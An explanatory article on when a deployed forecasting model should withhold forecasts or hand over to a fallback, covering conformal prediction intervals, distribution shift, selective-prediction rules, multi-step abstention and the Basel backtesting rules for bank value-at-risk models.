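# When a deployed forecasting model should abstain: handing over to a fallback after interval misses and rising error

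## Forecasts, prediction intervals and fallbacks

Forecasting models predict quantities whose true values become known later, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next week's hospital admissions or the loss on a bank's trading book. A deployed model produces a new forecast every day or every hour, and staff or software act on it, often without checking it. Some of these forecasts will be bad, because a day is unusual or because the process behind the data has changed since the model was last fitted. A common precaution is to let the model abstain, which means withholding all or part of a forecast so that a fallback decides instead. The fallback may be a simpler model, a fixed rule or a person. Researchers and practitioners disagree about what should trigger abstention.

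The running example is an electricity company whose model, trained on years of demand and weather records, forecasts the next day's peak demand each morning. A point forecast is a single number, say 15,000 megawatts (MW), which is of limited use to whoever schedules the power stations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a continuous quantity has zero probability of exactly equalling any one predicted value. So the model also issues a 90% prediction interval, a range such as 14,480 to 15,520 MW that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. A day on which demand falls outside the range is a miss (banks call it an exception). Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, or one minus the miss rate. Even 90% intervals that work perfectly miss on about 36 days a year, so a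 single miss is weak evidence that something is wrong with the model.

The company's fallback is the seasonal naive rule, which uses last Wednesday's demand as the forecast for next Wednesday. The rule is crude, but it needs no retraining, and the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that it is optimal when each observation depends only on the one a season earlier, plus random noise.

### Building an interval from past errors

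Split conformal prediction puts an interval around any point forecast, using only the forecaster's own past errors. The company divides its history in two. It fits the model on the older part, then has the fitted model forecast every day of the newer part, the calibration set, and records how far each forecast was from the demand that followed. The model never saw those days in training, so its errors there are a fairer guide to future errors than its errors on the training data. With n recorded errors and a tolerated miss rate α, the company sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

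k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus that error.

Suppose the calibration set has nineteen days, with these errors in MW: 20, 45, 60, 85, 110, 130, 150, 175, 200, 220, 250, 280, 310, 340, 380, 420, 470, 520 and 710. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The eighteenth smallest error is 520 MW, so a forecast of 15,000 MW gets the interval 14,480 to 15,520 MW.

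The eighteenth-smallest error, 520 MW, sets the interval's width because of where tomorrow's error could rank among the nineteen old ones. If nothing distinguishes tomorrow from the calibration days, its error is equally likely to take any of the twenty places in the combined ranking. In eighteen of those places it is no larger than 520 MW, which gives a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the model is poor, though a poor model will have a wide interval. With fewer than nine calibration errors, k exceeds n and the only valid 90% interval is infinitely wide.

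The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have had. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, stresses that with the one set the company has, the probability of a miss can be well above 10%. The nineteen days here are only for illustration, and a real system would use hundreds.

The same method works for the fallback's intervals. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) builds them from the differences between each observation and the one a season earlier. Without this step, the intervals can be too narrow. In a test in *pyconformal* (2026) on hourly demand in Victoria, Australia, a standard software package's default 90% intervals around seasonal naive forecasts contained only 64.7% of outcomes. Split conformal intervals were wider and reached 90% coverage.

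Tests differ on whether a learned model or a simple fallback rule gives better intervals, so neither can be assumed safer. On six datasets with forecasts many steps ahead, Manokhin found that a trained neural forecaster's 95% intervals contained the outcome 66% of the time, against 84–85% for simple rules with conformal intervals. In one-step-ahead forecasts across 2,217 series, however, the seasonal rule beat the learned conformal methods on only 2–12% of series, on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

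### Exchangeability, and why shift breaks it

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the data is the same in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but daily demand is not, because hot days tend to follow hot days. If the calibration set comes from a mild spring, its errors are mostly small, and the error on the second day of a July heatwave is not a random draw from the same distribution.

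Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the data after the model was fitted or calibrated. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose daily traffic permanently triples after a viral video. Every forecast is now too low, and the old errors can't be used to predict the new ones. The electricity company might see a similar shift if a cluster of factories added 400 MW to every day's demand. A forecast that would have been 200 MW too low would then be 600 MW too low, which is outside the interval, and none of the nineteen old errors would reflect the change.

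In simulations, Stocker and colleagues fitted a simple forecaster on 300 points, calibrated it on the next 300 and tested it on 300 more. When the series had ordinary day-to-day dependence but no shift, interval coverage stayed close to 90%. When the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period, coverage fell to about 84%. Dependence alone therefore seems fairly harmless on average, and shift is the main problem. Better ways of calculating intervals can't remove that problem entirely. Fang proves that, without assumptions about the shift, any method that issues a bounded interval on a given day is open to a change that makes a miss on that day almost certain.

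Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put 90% split conformal intervals around the New York grid operator's day-ahead demand forecasts and recalibrated them daily. From 2014 to August 2026, the intervals contained 89.5% of 111,010 hourly outcomes and had an average width of 1,017 MW. Coverage over the whole period was very close to the target, but it was 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019.

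A year of low interval coverage may be due to chance, because persistent errors make misses cluster. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, examined this with New England's demand forecasts, using intervals of plus or minus 549 MW that they kept fixed through 2025. The intervals covered 91.2% of actual demand values that year. If the errors were exchangeable, yearly coverage should fall between 89.1% and 90.9% about 95% of the time, and 91.2% would count as abnormal. When they instead estimated the range from blocks of consecutive past errors, which preserve the clustering, it widened to 84.4% to 93.5%, so neither 91.2% nor 85% would be unusual. The wider range is more believable given how persistent the errors were, which makes a drop of a few percentage points in yearly coverage weak grounds for withdrawing a model.

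### Two meanings of "coverage"

In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. In papers on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, it means the share of cases the model answers. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning for forecasts. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) uses "retained coverage", and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as a synonym. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses "coverage" for the share of cases accepted, although it also builds conformal sets, and a thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), uses both meanings. The share of forecasts issued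 can be called more plainly the release rate.

Invented figures for the electricity company show how much the two can differ. They cover 100 days on which the model issued every forecast.

| Days | Number | Outcomes inside the interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 20 | 14 | 450 MW |
| Other | 80 | 76 | 200 MW |
| All | 100 | 90 | 250 MW |

Suppose the model now abstains on the 20 hot days, so its release rate is 80%. Of the 80 intervals it releases, 76 contain the outcome, which gives a coverage of 95%. The same forecasts give different coverage if abstentions are counted too. Fang treats an abstention as an unbounded interval, which can never miss, so coverage becomes 96 out of 100. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) considers treating an abstention as an empty set, which always misses. Coverage is then 76 out of 100, and a limit on misses restricts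 abstentions as well as errors. Counting only released intervals keeps errors separate from abstentions.

The table also shows that intervals with 90% coverage overall can have much lower coverage on particular days. On hot days, only 14 of 20 outcomes (70%) fell inside the intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that the conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases, and that coverage can be far lower in a subset picked out for attention. A company that looks at its intervals mainly in heatwaves is picking out such a subset.

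Errors need the same care as misses. Selective risk is the average loss on the forecasts that the model releases:

selective risk = (sum of losses on released forecasts) ÷ (number of released forecasts).

The loss can be any measure of error. Xie and Alsinglawi use squared error, and the table uses the error in MW. Abstaining on the hot days cuts selective risk from 250 to 200 MW. Conditional error is the average loss under stated conditions, such as hot days, whether or not the model releases its forecasts. For hot days it is 450 MW. A model can have a low selective risk and a high conditional error if it abstains under those conditions.

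Neither number includes the fallback's errors, which also affect the company. If the fallback, which uses last week's demand as its forecast, is off by an average of 600 MW on the hot days, abstaining raises the company's overall error from 250 to 280 MW. If it is off by only 300 MW, abstaining lowers the overall error to 220 MW.

### One forecast or the whole model

Withholding tomorrow's forecast is a different decision from withdrawing the model. The company must decide whether to withhold the forecast before it knows the outcome, based on whatever marks that day as doubtful. Withdrawing the model means using the fallback for all forecasts until the model meets some condition for return, and this decision usually rests on a record of past misses or errors. If the model does badly only in heatwaves, the company has reason to withhold its forecasts only in heatwaves. The new factories are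 a reason to withdraw the model, because they add 400 MW to demand on mild days too.

There are four competing views on what the company should do. The first is to abstain on individual forecasts, releasing each one only when a score of its likely error is low enough. The second is to withdraw the model once its interval misses or errors pass a limit. The third is to keep using the model but widen its intervals after misses, so that coverage recovers without a handover. The fourth is to hand over to the fallback only when there is evidence that it would do better.

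Much of the disagreement is about which signals to trust. Inácio and colleagues warn that wide intervals, which suggest uncertainty, need not go with large errors, and that narrow ones can occur in conditions the model consistently gets wrong. A record of misses is harder to dismiss, but it takes time to build up. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 16%, as in the simulated shift, the company should expect about five misses a month instead of three, but there are also plenty of months with five misses when the model is healthy. Checking the record every day raises an alarm sooner. It also makes false alarms more likely, unless the test allows for repeated looks, as wealth processes do (running products that tend to grow only if the miss rate or loss exceeds its limit).

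Abstaining can also do harm if the fallback makes large errors on the days it takes over, and the company may never have measured its errors on such days. The company has to choose how many interval misses, over how many days, justify a handover, and how long the model must then forecast well in the background before the company uses it again.

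## Abstaining forecast by forecast

The electricity company usually knows a day ahead that a heatwave is coming, and that the model's errors are more than twice as large on hot days. It can withhold a hot day's forecast before anyone acts on it, whereas a rule based on past misses would trigger only after the bad forecasts had gone out. The company also keeps the model's good forecasts for the rest of the year.

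The case for abstaining forecast by forecast is even stronger when the fallback is a person with limited time. An engineer who can work through two forecasts a week by hand should get the two hardest. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) defends abstention as a way to let the model handle most cases while people deal with a fixed share that are too difficult for it. The company then needs a threshold for the likely error above which the model abstains.

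### Chow's rule

The classic threshold comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition, where a model chooses among a few possible answers. Suppose the company's model only has to say whether tomorrow's peak will exceed 16,000 MW, the level at which a reserve power station must run. A wrong answer costs £50,000, and calling in an engineer to decide costs £10,000. If the model's likelier answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs (1 − p) × £50,000 on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

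(1 − p) × 50,000 > 10,000,

which means when p is below 0.8. If the cost of an error is set to 1 and the cost of rejecting to c, Chow's rule is to abstain when p < 1 − c. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a company whose engineer cost more than half as much as an error would never abstain.

The same comparison works for any loss. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare the loss assigned to abstaining with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss given everything known when the model makes its forecast. The best policy is to abstain whenever the conditional risk is higher.

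For a forecast of a continuous quantity, the usual loss is the squared error. Write μ for the mean of tomorrow's demand given today's information, σ² for its variance around that mean, and f for the forecast. Then

expected squared error = σ² + (f − μ)².

The best possible forecast from the available information is μ, which removes the second term and leaves σ². The rule for squared error is therefore to withhold the forecast when the conditional variance σ² exceeds the penalty for withholding it, as Denis and colleagues proved.

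Suppose the company judges that calling the engineer is as bad as a 300 MW error, which is 90,000 MW² when squared. The forecast goes out on a mild day with a standard deviation of 200 MW, because the variance of 40,000 MW² is below that threshold, but the engineer decides on a hot day when the standard deviation is 450 MW and the variance is 202,500 MW². *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) allows the penalty for rejecting a forecast to differ from case to case. That matters if the fallback is last week's demand, because the penalty is then that rule's expected squared error, which may also be high in a heatwave.

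The ideal rule depends on σ², which is unknown. Denis and colleagues estimate it by fitting a second model to the forecaster's past squared errors, using the same inputs. Cheng and colleagues avoid estimating it by training the forecaster together with a second output that decides whether to release each forecast. The training penalty is roughly the squared error for a released forecast and the cost of rejecting for a withheld one. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the penalty, this training leads to the same decisions as the ideal rule.

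### Error against release rate

Chow's rule needs a penalty for abstaining, and researchers disagree on whether companies can supply one. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. Denis and colleagues add that any fixed penalty leaves the release rate uncontrolled, so the model might abstain far more often than planned. Cheng and colleagues argue that a penalty is easier to specify than a rate. Which is easier seems to depend on the fallback. A company that hands forecasts to one engineer can set a rate from how many the engineer can handle, while a company that falls back on a simple rule can measure that rule's errors and use them to set the penalty.

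Instead of setting a price for abstaining, the company can minimize selective risk while releasing at least a share c of forecasts, or release as many forecasts as possible while keeping selective risk under a limit. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems, as well as Chow's version with a price, have a solution of the same form. The company releases forecasts whose conditional risk is below a threshold and withholds those above it, using a weighted coin toss for ties if necessary. The threshold depends on the problem. For an 80% release rate under squared error, it is the 80th percentile of σ² across days. For a limit on selective risk, it is usually higher than the limit, because selective risk is an average and very safe forecasts offset some riskier ones.

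A risk-coverage curve shows what every possible threshold would give ("coverage" here means the release rate). *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the procedure: move the threshold through its whole range and, at each setting, record the share of cases released and the average loss on them. Suppose the company ranks five forecasts from safest to riskiest, and their errors turn out to be 100, 200, 150, 250 and 550 MW. The curve then has these points:

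| Release rate | Average error, ranked by score | Average error, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 40% | 150 MW | 125 MW |
| 60% | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| 80% | 175 MW | 175 MW |
| 100% | 250 MW | 250 MW |

At a release rate of 100%, every score gives the same average error because the model never abstains. As the release rate falls, a useful score lowers the average error, random abstention leaves it at about 250 MW, and a score that withholds the better forecasts raises it. No real score can beat the oracle, which ranks forecasts by their actual errors. In the example, the score puts the second and third forecasts in the wrong order, but this matters only at a release rate of 40%, where the cut-off falls between them.

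Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the selective risk the company could expect if it picked its release rate at random. Companies don't pick the rate that way, so the risk at the planned rate is more useful. *Knowing When Not to Answer* also gives the risk at release rates of 80% and 90%. Comparing curves from two different forecasters can mislead, since one curve may be lower simply because that forecaster is more accurate, even if its score is no better at ranking its forecasts.

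### Forecasts many steps ahead

The company also forecasts the peaks of the next four days together, to plan when to start and stop its power stations. If it applied Chow's rule to each day separately, it might release days 1, 3 and 4 and leave the plan without a forecast for day 2. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting*, derive the best rules when the released steps must form an unbroken run. They consider full abstention, which releases the whole forecast or nothing; partial abstention, which releases the steps from the first up to some cut-off; and interval abstention, which can release any unbroken run of steps.

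Their objective is to minimise selective risk, counted per released step, and the constraint is that at least a share c of all steps must go out on average. Write ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on up to ρ_H for the conditional risk at each of the H steps. The optimal rules are then:

- Full abstention releases the forecast if ρ₁ + … + ρ_H is below a threshold τ.
- Partial abstention releases steps 1 to e, with e chosen to minimise (ρ₁ + … + ρ_e) − γe.
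- Interval abstention releases steps s to e, chosen to minimise (ρ_s + … + ρ_e) − γ(e − s + 1).

The reward γ for each released step has two parts. The first equals the selective risk at the optimum, because releasing a step less risky than the current average lowers that average. If the model would still release too few steps with this reward alone, the constraint adds a second part to make longer runs worthwhile.

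Suppose thunderstorms may or may not break a heatwave tomorrow, after which the weather should settle. The conditional risks for the four days, in thousands of MW², are 90, 30, 20 and 60. Take τ as 180 and γ as 50, although in practice the company would calibrate γ separately for partial and interval abstention. The main candidates are:

| Days released | Total risk | Reward | Risk minus reward |
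|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 1–2 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 1–3 | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| 1–4 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 2–4 | 110 | 150 | −40 |

Full abstention withholds every forecast because the total of 200 is over the threshold. Partial abstention has to start on day 1, and its best choice is to release days 1 to 3. It releases day 1, even though that day's risk is nearly twice the reward, because that is the only way to release days 2 and 3. Interval abstention skips day 1 and releases only days 2 and 3, which lowers the average risk per day from about 47 to 25.

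The rules need an estimate of each ρ. Stradiotti and colleagues train one neural network with two outputs for every step, the forecast f and a variance v. If y is the outcome, training minimises

w × [½ log v + (y − f)² ÷ 2v].

If the variance v is too small, the second term in the bracket becomes large when the forecast is badly wrong, and if v is too large, the first term rises. On average, the bracket is smallest when v equals the expected squared error. The weight w is the predicted standard deviation, treated as a constant during training. Without this weight, volatile cases would have little influence on the forecasts, because dividing by v shrinks their errors.

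To set τ for an 80% release rate, the company sums the predicted variances within each of, say, 200 forecasts not used in training, sorts the totals and takes the 160th smallest. To set γ, it adjusts the value until the average number of steps released matches the target. This search works because a larger reward never shortens the released run. If no single value gives the exact rate, the method switches at random between the two nearest values.

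This calibration doesn't use outcomes, so the company can redo it without waiting to observe demand. It therefore sets only how many forecast steps are issued and doesn't check their accuracy. To guarantee an error rate, the company would have to set thresholds using observed outcomes.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on 24 public datasets, with 380 to 38,400 series each and forecasts of 6 to 50 steps. They compared full abstention with three rivals that also release or withhold whole forecasts. Two of these rank forecasts by the total width of their prediction intervals, one with conformal intervals and the other with intervals the network learns directly. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, makes 100 forecasts with parts of the network switched off at random and uses their spread. Another comparison, "first 80%", always keeps the first 80% of the steps. The table gives the mean squared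 error per released step at an 80% release rate, on each dataset's own scale:

| Dataset | Full | Partial | Interval | Best whole-forecast rival | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian power demand | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| UK COVID-19 cases | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.291 | 0.395 |
| US temperatures | 0.692 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.807 | 0.742 |
| Heartbeats | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
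| Leaf outlines | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.504 |

Across all datasets and release rates from 70% to 95%, full abstention's average error was 14% lower than that of each of the two interval-width methods and 19% lower than dropout's. Partial abstention cut the error by another 7%, and interval abstention by 2% more. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so the best run of steps normally starts at step 1. That gain was larger on the Italian power data, where interval abstention had 12% less error than full abstention.

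There were exceptions. On the leaf outlines, the learned intervals ranked whole forecasts better than the predicted variances did. On recordings of engine noise, always keeping the first 70% of steps gave an error of 0.464, lower than full abstention's 0.482. On the COVID-19 data, the gap between full abstention and dropout was small, and the results varied so much across the ten random splits that the gap is weak evidence that either method is better.

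Part of the advantage may also come from better forecasts. The competing methods train the same basic network differently, so both their forecasts and their rankings differ. If the advantage came from the ranking, it should be small when nearly all forecasts are released and grow as the model abstains more. This happened on global temperatures, where the lead over conformal interval width was 7% at a 95% release rate and 29% at 70%. On the power use of refrigeration devices, however, the lead was already 18% at 95% and grew only to 23%, so most of it probably has little to do with abstention.

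### Forecasts of several quantities at once

A network that forecasts demand in several regions can go wrong in a way that is hard to see in any one region. If demand in two neighbouring regions normally rises and falls together, a forecast of a sharp rise in one and a fall in the other is suspicious, even when each would be believable alone. Xie and Alsinglawi add a score for this kind of inconsistency. During training, their method learns a weight A_ij for each pair of variables, which is large when the two tend to move together. The structural energy of a forecast for D variables is

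E = (1/D²) × Σ A_ij × (squared gap between the forecasts for i and j),

where the sum runs over all pairs and the gap is added up over all time steps. The company withholds the forecasts with the highest energy.

A simple example has two regions, one time step, demand on a common scale and a weight of 0.5 in each direction. Forecasts of 1.0 and 0.8 differ by 0.2 and have an energy of 0.01. Forecasts of 1.0 and −0.5 have an energy of 0.56, so the company would withhold them first.

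Training has three aims: accurate forecasts, low energy on observed outcomes, and a high correlation between a forecast's energy and its error. The second aim, which counts hard-to-forecast periods more heavily, is meant to make the weights A reflect real relationships. Without the third, abstaining on half of the PatchTST network's weather forecasts raised the error by 8%, whereas the full method cut it by 21%.

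Xie and Alsinglawi also prove that if related variables stay close together, a high enough energy guarantees some minimum error. Low energy doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because the forecast can be consistent across regions and wrong in all of them. The score is also unreliable for variables that normally move in opposite directions or one after the other, since it only measures how far apart they are.

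They mainly compare the structural score with the time-energy model (TEM), an earlier method that gives each forecast a single score for how plausible it looks as a whole. They tested 84 combinations of seven datasets, four forecasting networks and three release rates (50%, 70% and 90%). The structural score gave a lower error than TEM in 69 of them, including all 24 on electricity use and weather. The table shows mean squared error at a 70% release rate for some of these combinations. The error predictor is a simpler method that tries to predict each forecast's error directly.

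| Dataset and network | No abstention | TEM | Error predictor | Structural energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, PatchTST | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.180 |
| Weather, PatchTST | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.149 | 0.138 |
| Transformer readings (ETTh2), PatchTST | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| Transformer readings (ETTh2), TimesNet | 0.263 | 0.253 | not tested | 0.317 |

TEM is a weak baseline here, because abstaining by its score left a higher error than releasing every forecast in about half of the 84 combinations. When the structural score is compared with the error predictor instead, its advantage on electricity shrinks from about 10% to 3%, though it is still 18% on the transformer readings with PatchTST. Abstaining by the structural score also gave a higher error than not abstaining in 11 combinations, and the last row shows one of the worst. Xie and Alsinglawi conclude that the structural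 score complements a score for the whole forecast and should not replace one.

These results use thresholds taken from the test data, which fixes the release rate exactly and shows only how well each score ranks forecasts. A company can't set thresholds this way in advance. When Xie and Alsinglawi instead set them on validation data and applied them unchanged to the test data, in six cases, three for each score, a threshold meant to release 50% or 70% of forecasts released none. In another case, the structural score's error was identical to the error without abstention at all three target rates, which suggests that it withheld almost nothing. The large improvements in this second test are therefore hard to interpret, because a score may have had a low error either because it ranked forecasts well or because it released far fewer than intended.

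### Whether the ranking holds in deployment

All these methods assume that the forecasts with the highest estimated risk will still have the largest errors once the model is in use. Franc and colleagues prove that the risk scores only need to put cases in the same order as their true conditional risk, even if the values are wrong. If the company's estimated variances are all half the true ones, a threshold at their 80th percentile still withholds the same days. Chow's rule needs accurate values because it compares each estimated variance with a fixed limit. With a limit of 90,000 MW², the company would issue a forecast for a day whose true variance is 120,000 MW² if it estimated the variance at 60,000 MW².

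The order need not be perfect either. Denis and colleagues show that a wrong decision adds only the difference between the day's true variance and the threshold to the expected loss, so misordering two days near the threshold adds little. Xie and Alsinglawi show that selective risk rises by at most the share of released forecasts that should have been withheld, multiplied by the largest possible loss. If 4 of 80 released forecasts are wrong choices and no error exceeds 1,000 MW, the average error rises by at most 50 MW. The bound is less reassuring after a distribution shift, when the largest error may be much bigger than any in the records.

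Estimation errors can be larger for some groups of cases than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The company could similarly use one threshold for hot days and another for the rest, if it had enough hot days to set the first.

A change in how forecasts rank by difficulty is more serious. If thousands of homes install solar panels, sunny spring days may become the hardest to forecast, because cloud affects how much power those homes take from the grid. A model using a score trained in earlier years would still withhold its forecasts for heatwaves and issue those for sunny spring days. One response is to base the score on general features of the recent data, such as trend and seasonality, which may carry over to new conditions. However,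 Inácio and colleagues found that even such a score ranked errors less well in a new domain.

The tests by Stradiotti and colleagues provide little evidence about changes of this kind. They split each dataset at random by series, so the COVID-19 model was trained on some local authorities and tested on others over the same 110 days. That is a fair test of how well the method would work in a new region, but the company needs to know how well it will work next summer. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes exchangeable series and handles only ambiguity, where the outcome is uncertain given familiar inputs. They leave novelty, where the inputs are unlike anything in training, to later work. There is therefore good evidence for abstaining forecast by forecast in recurring difficulties such as heatwaves, where the model has made enough forecasts for the company to learn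 how large its errors are.

It is much weaker for lasting changes, and even a correct ranking may not help with those. When the new factories add 400 MW to every day's demand, the expected squared error rises from 40,000 to 200,000 MW² on a mild day and from 202,500 to 362,500 MW² on a hot day. The ranking is still correct because hot days have the larger error, but mild days are now also well above the 90,000 MW² at which the company would rather call the engineer. The estimated variances were learned before the factories opened, so they do not include the increase. A company that had set its threshold to release 80% of forecasts would still release about that share, and most of those forecasts would be far too low.

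## Withdrawing a model after too many misses: the rule for banks

The electricity company would notice within weeks that something had changed if it counted its misses, even if it didn't know about the new factories and the scores for individual days still looked normal. With the extra 400 MW of demand, any forecast that would have been more than 120 MW too low now misses by more than the 520 MW margin. Fourteen of the nineteen calibration errors were larger than 120 MW. If half of those were forecasts that were too low, the miss rate would rise from 10% to more than a third.

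Bank regulators have the most detailed rule for withdrawing a model because of its record. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national regulators turn into law, lets a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a model that understates its risk. Under the Basel Committee's *MAR30 Internal models approach*, supervisors approve a model only if it has a proven track record, and they can require a period of live testing first. The model must then continue to perform well to stay approved.

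### Value-at-risk as a one-sided interval

Supervisors check a bank's forecasts of value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a set of positions could lose over a given period at a stated confidence level. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% is £10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Value-at-risk sets the lower end of a prediction interval for the day's result. The interval has no upper end because a surprisingly large profit does no harm. A day on which the loss exceeds the value-at-risk is called an exception.

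Comparing these forecasts with what happened is called backtesting. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* uses the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. Over that period, a correct 99% model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

The bank has to count exceptions twice. One count uses its actual profits and losses, which also reflect trades made during the day. The other uses hypothetical results, meaning what the bank would have gained or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions unchanged. The hypothetical count is the fairer test of the model, because value-at-risk describes those fixed positions, but the actual count can reveal risks the bank takes on during the day. The larger count applies, so a bank with four actual and six hypothetical exceptions has six.

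A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce a value-at-risk figure or a profit figure for it. Without this provision, a bank could avoid exceptions by faking a system failure on volatile mornings. But the provision also means that a bank incurs an exception whenever it abstains from a single day's forecast, even if it has good reason to doubt that day's figure.

### Green, amber and red

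For the bank as a whole, the number of exceptions sets a multiplier on the model's capital requirement. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, with a multiplier of 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92, and ten or more put it in the red zone, at 2.00. If the model's requirement is £100 million before multiplying, the bank needs £150 million of capital with four exceptions, £170 million with five and £200 million with ten. Supervisors can add further amounts for other weaknesses.

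The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains how the increases are calculated. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's value-at-risk covers 98% of outcomes instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times as far from the mean as the 98th, so the bank's figure needs to be 13% larger, and 1.50 × 1.13 is 1.70. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, and the same calculation gives 1.99. These increases may be too small, because markets produce more extreme days than a normal distribution would.

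So the first response to a poor record is to scale up the model's output, much as the electricity company might widen its intervals, and withdrawal comes later. In the red zone, the supervisor must raise the multiplier or may stop the bank from using the model. A model with severe problems in its basic integrity can be withdrawn in the amber zone too.

The zones exist because no single limit works well. The table combines the multipliers with the Committee's probabilities, which assume that exceptions are independent and equally likely each day. With a limit of five, a model fails if it has five or more exceptions.

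| Exceptions at which the model fails | Bank-wide multiplier | Chance that a correct model (99%) fails | Chance that a 98% model passes | Chance that a 97% model passes | Chance that a 95% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% | 6.5% |
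| 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| 13 | desk limit | 0.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 51.8% |

With a limit of five exceptions, about one correct model in nine receives a higher multiplier by chance, and a model that misses twice as often as it should still avoids one 44% of the time. Raising the limit to ten almost eliminates the unfair penalties, but then 78% of models with three times the permitted miss rate go unpenalized. Those models cover 97% of days instead of 99%, which is a substantial difference according to the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance* (an earlier version that took effect in December 2019). With normally distributed results, the correct value-at-risk is nearly 25% larger than one that covers only 97% of days.

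The earlier guidance puts the burden of proof on the bank in the uncertain middle zone, where the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception, and the guidance ranks the possible explanations by how serious they are. The most serious is that the system recorded positions wrongly, since the model was then never measuring the right thing. A model with too little detail is a lesser fault. Other exceptions come from chance, from market moves that no model predicted, or from trades made during the day. The size of a loss also matters, although a simple count of exceptions ignores it. A loss of three times the value-at-risk should worry a supervisor more than one that was 2% over.

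### The desk rule

The newer part of the system applies to each trading desk, a group of traders who run one set of positions. A desk loses the use of its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in twelve months. The bank must then replace the model with the standardised approach, a fixed formula whose risk weights regulators set, to calculate capital for all of the desk's positions.

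A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%, so both limits allow 4.8 times the expected number. This is lenient. As the bottom row of the table shows, a correct model has practically no chance of reaching 13 exceptions, but a model with five times the permitted miss rate stays in use more often than not. The 97.5% limit doesn't help much with such a model. If results are normally distributed and the model's only error is understating volatility, a desk whose 99% figure really covers 95% of days would have about 21 exceptions at the 97.5% level, well short of 30.

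One reason for a lenient limit is that a large bank may have dozens of desks, and a desk that exceeds the limit must stop using its model entirely. With 50 desks, all using correct models, a limit of five exceptions would move about five desks to the standardised approach every year by chance. If the desks that pass the tests account for less than 10% of the bank's total capital requirement for market risk, the whole bank, including those desks, loses the right to use models.

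Returning to a model takes longer than fixing it. The Committee sets explicit return conditions for desks that fail a companion check, the profit and loss attribution test. The test compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model calculates with those from the bank's main pricing systems. A desk fails if the rank correlation between the two series is below 0.70, or if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is above 0.12. To return, it needs a correlation above 0.80 and a gap below 0.09, and its exceptions over the past twelve months must be within the limits.

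A desk that fails only on exceptions must wait for its count to fall, because the limit applies to the most recent twelve months and banks retest desks every quarter. Suppose a desk has 13 exceptions in March and the bank repairs the model in April. Even if the repaired model never misses again, the desk stays on the standardised approach until the following March, when the first of those exceptions drops out of the twelve-month window. The bank also has to keep running the model in the background, since a missing figure would count as an exception.

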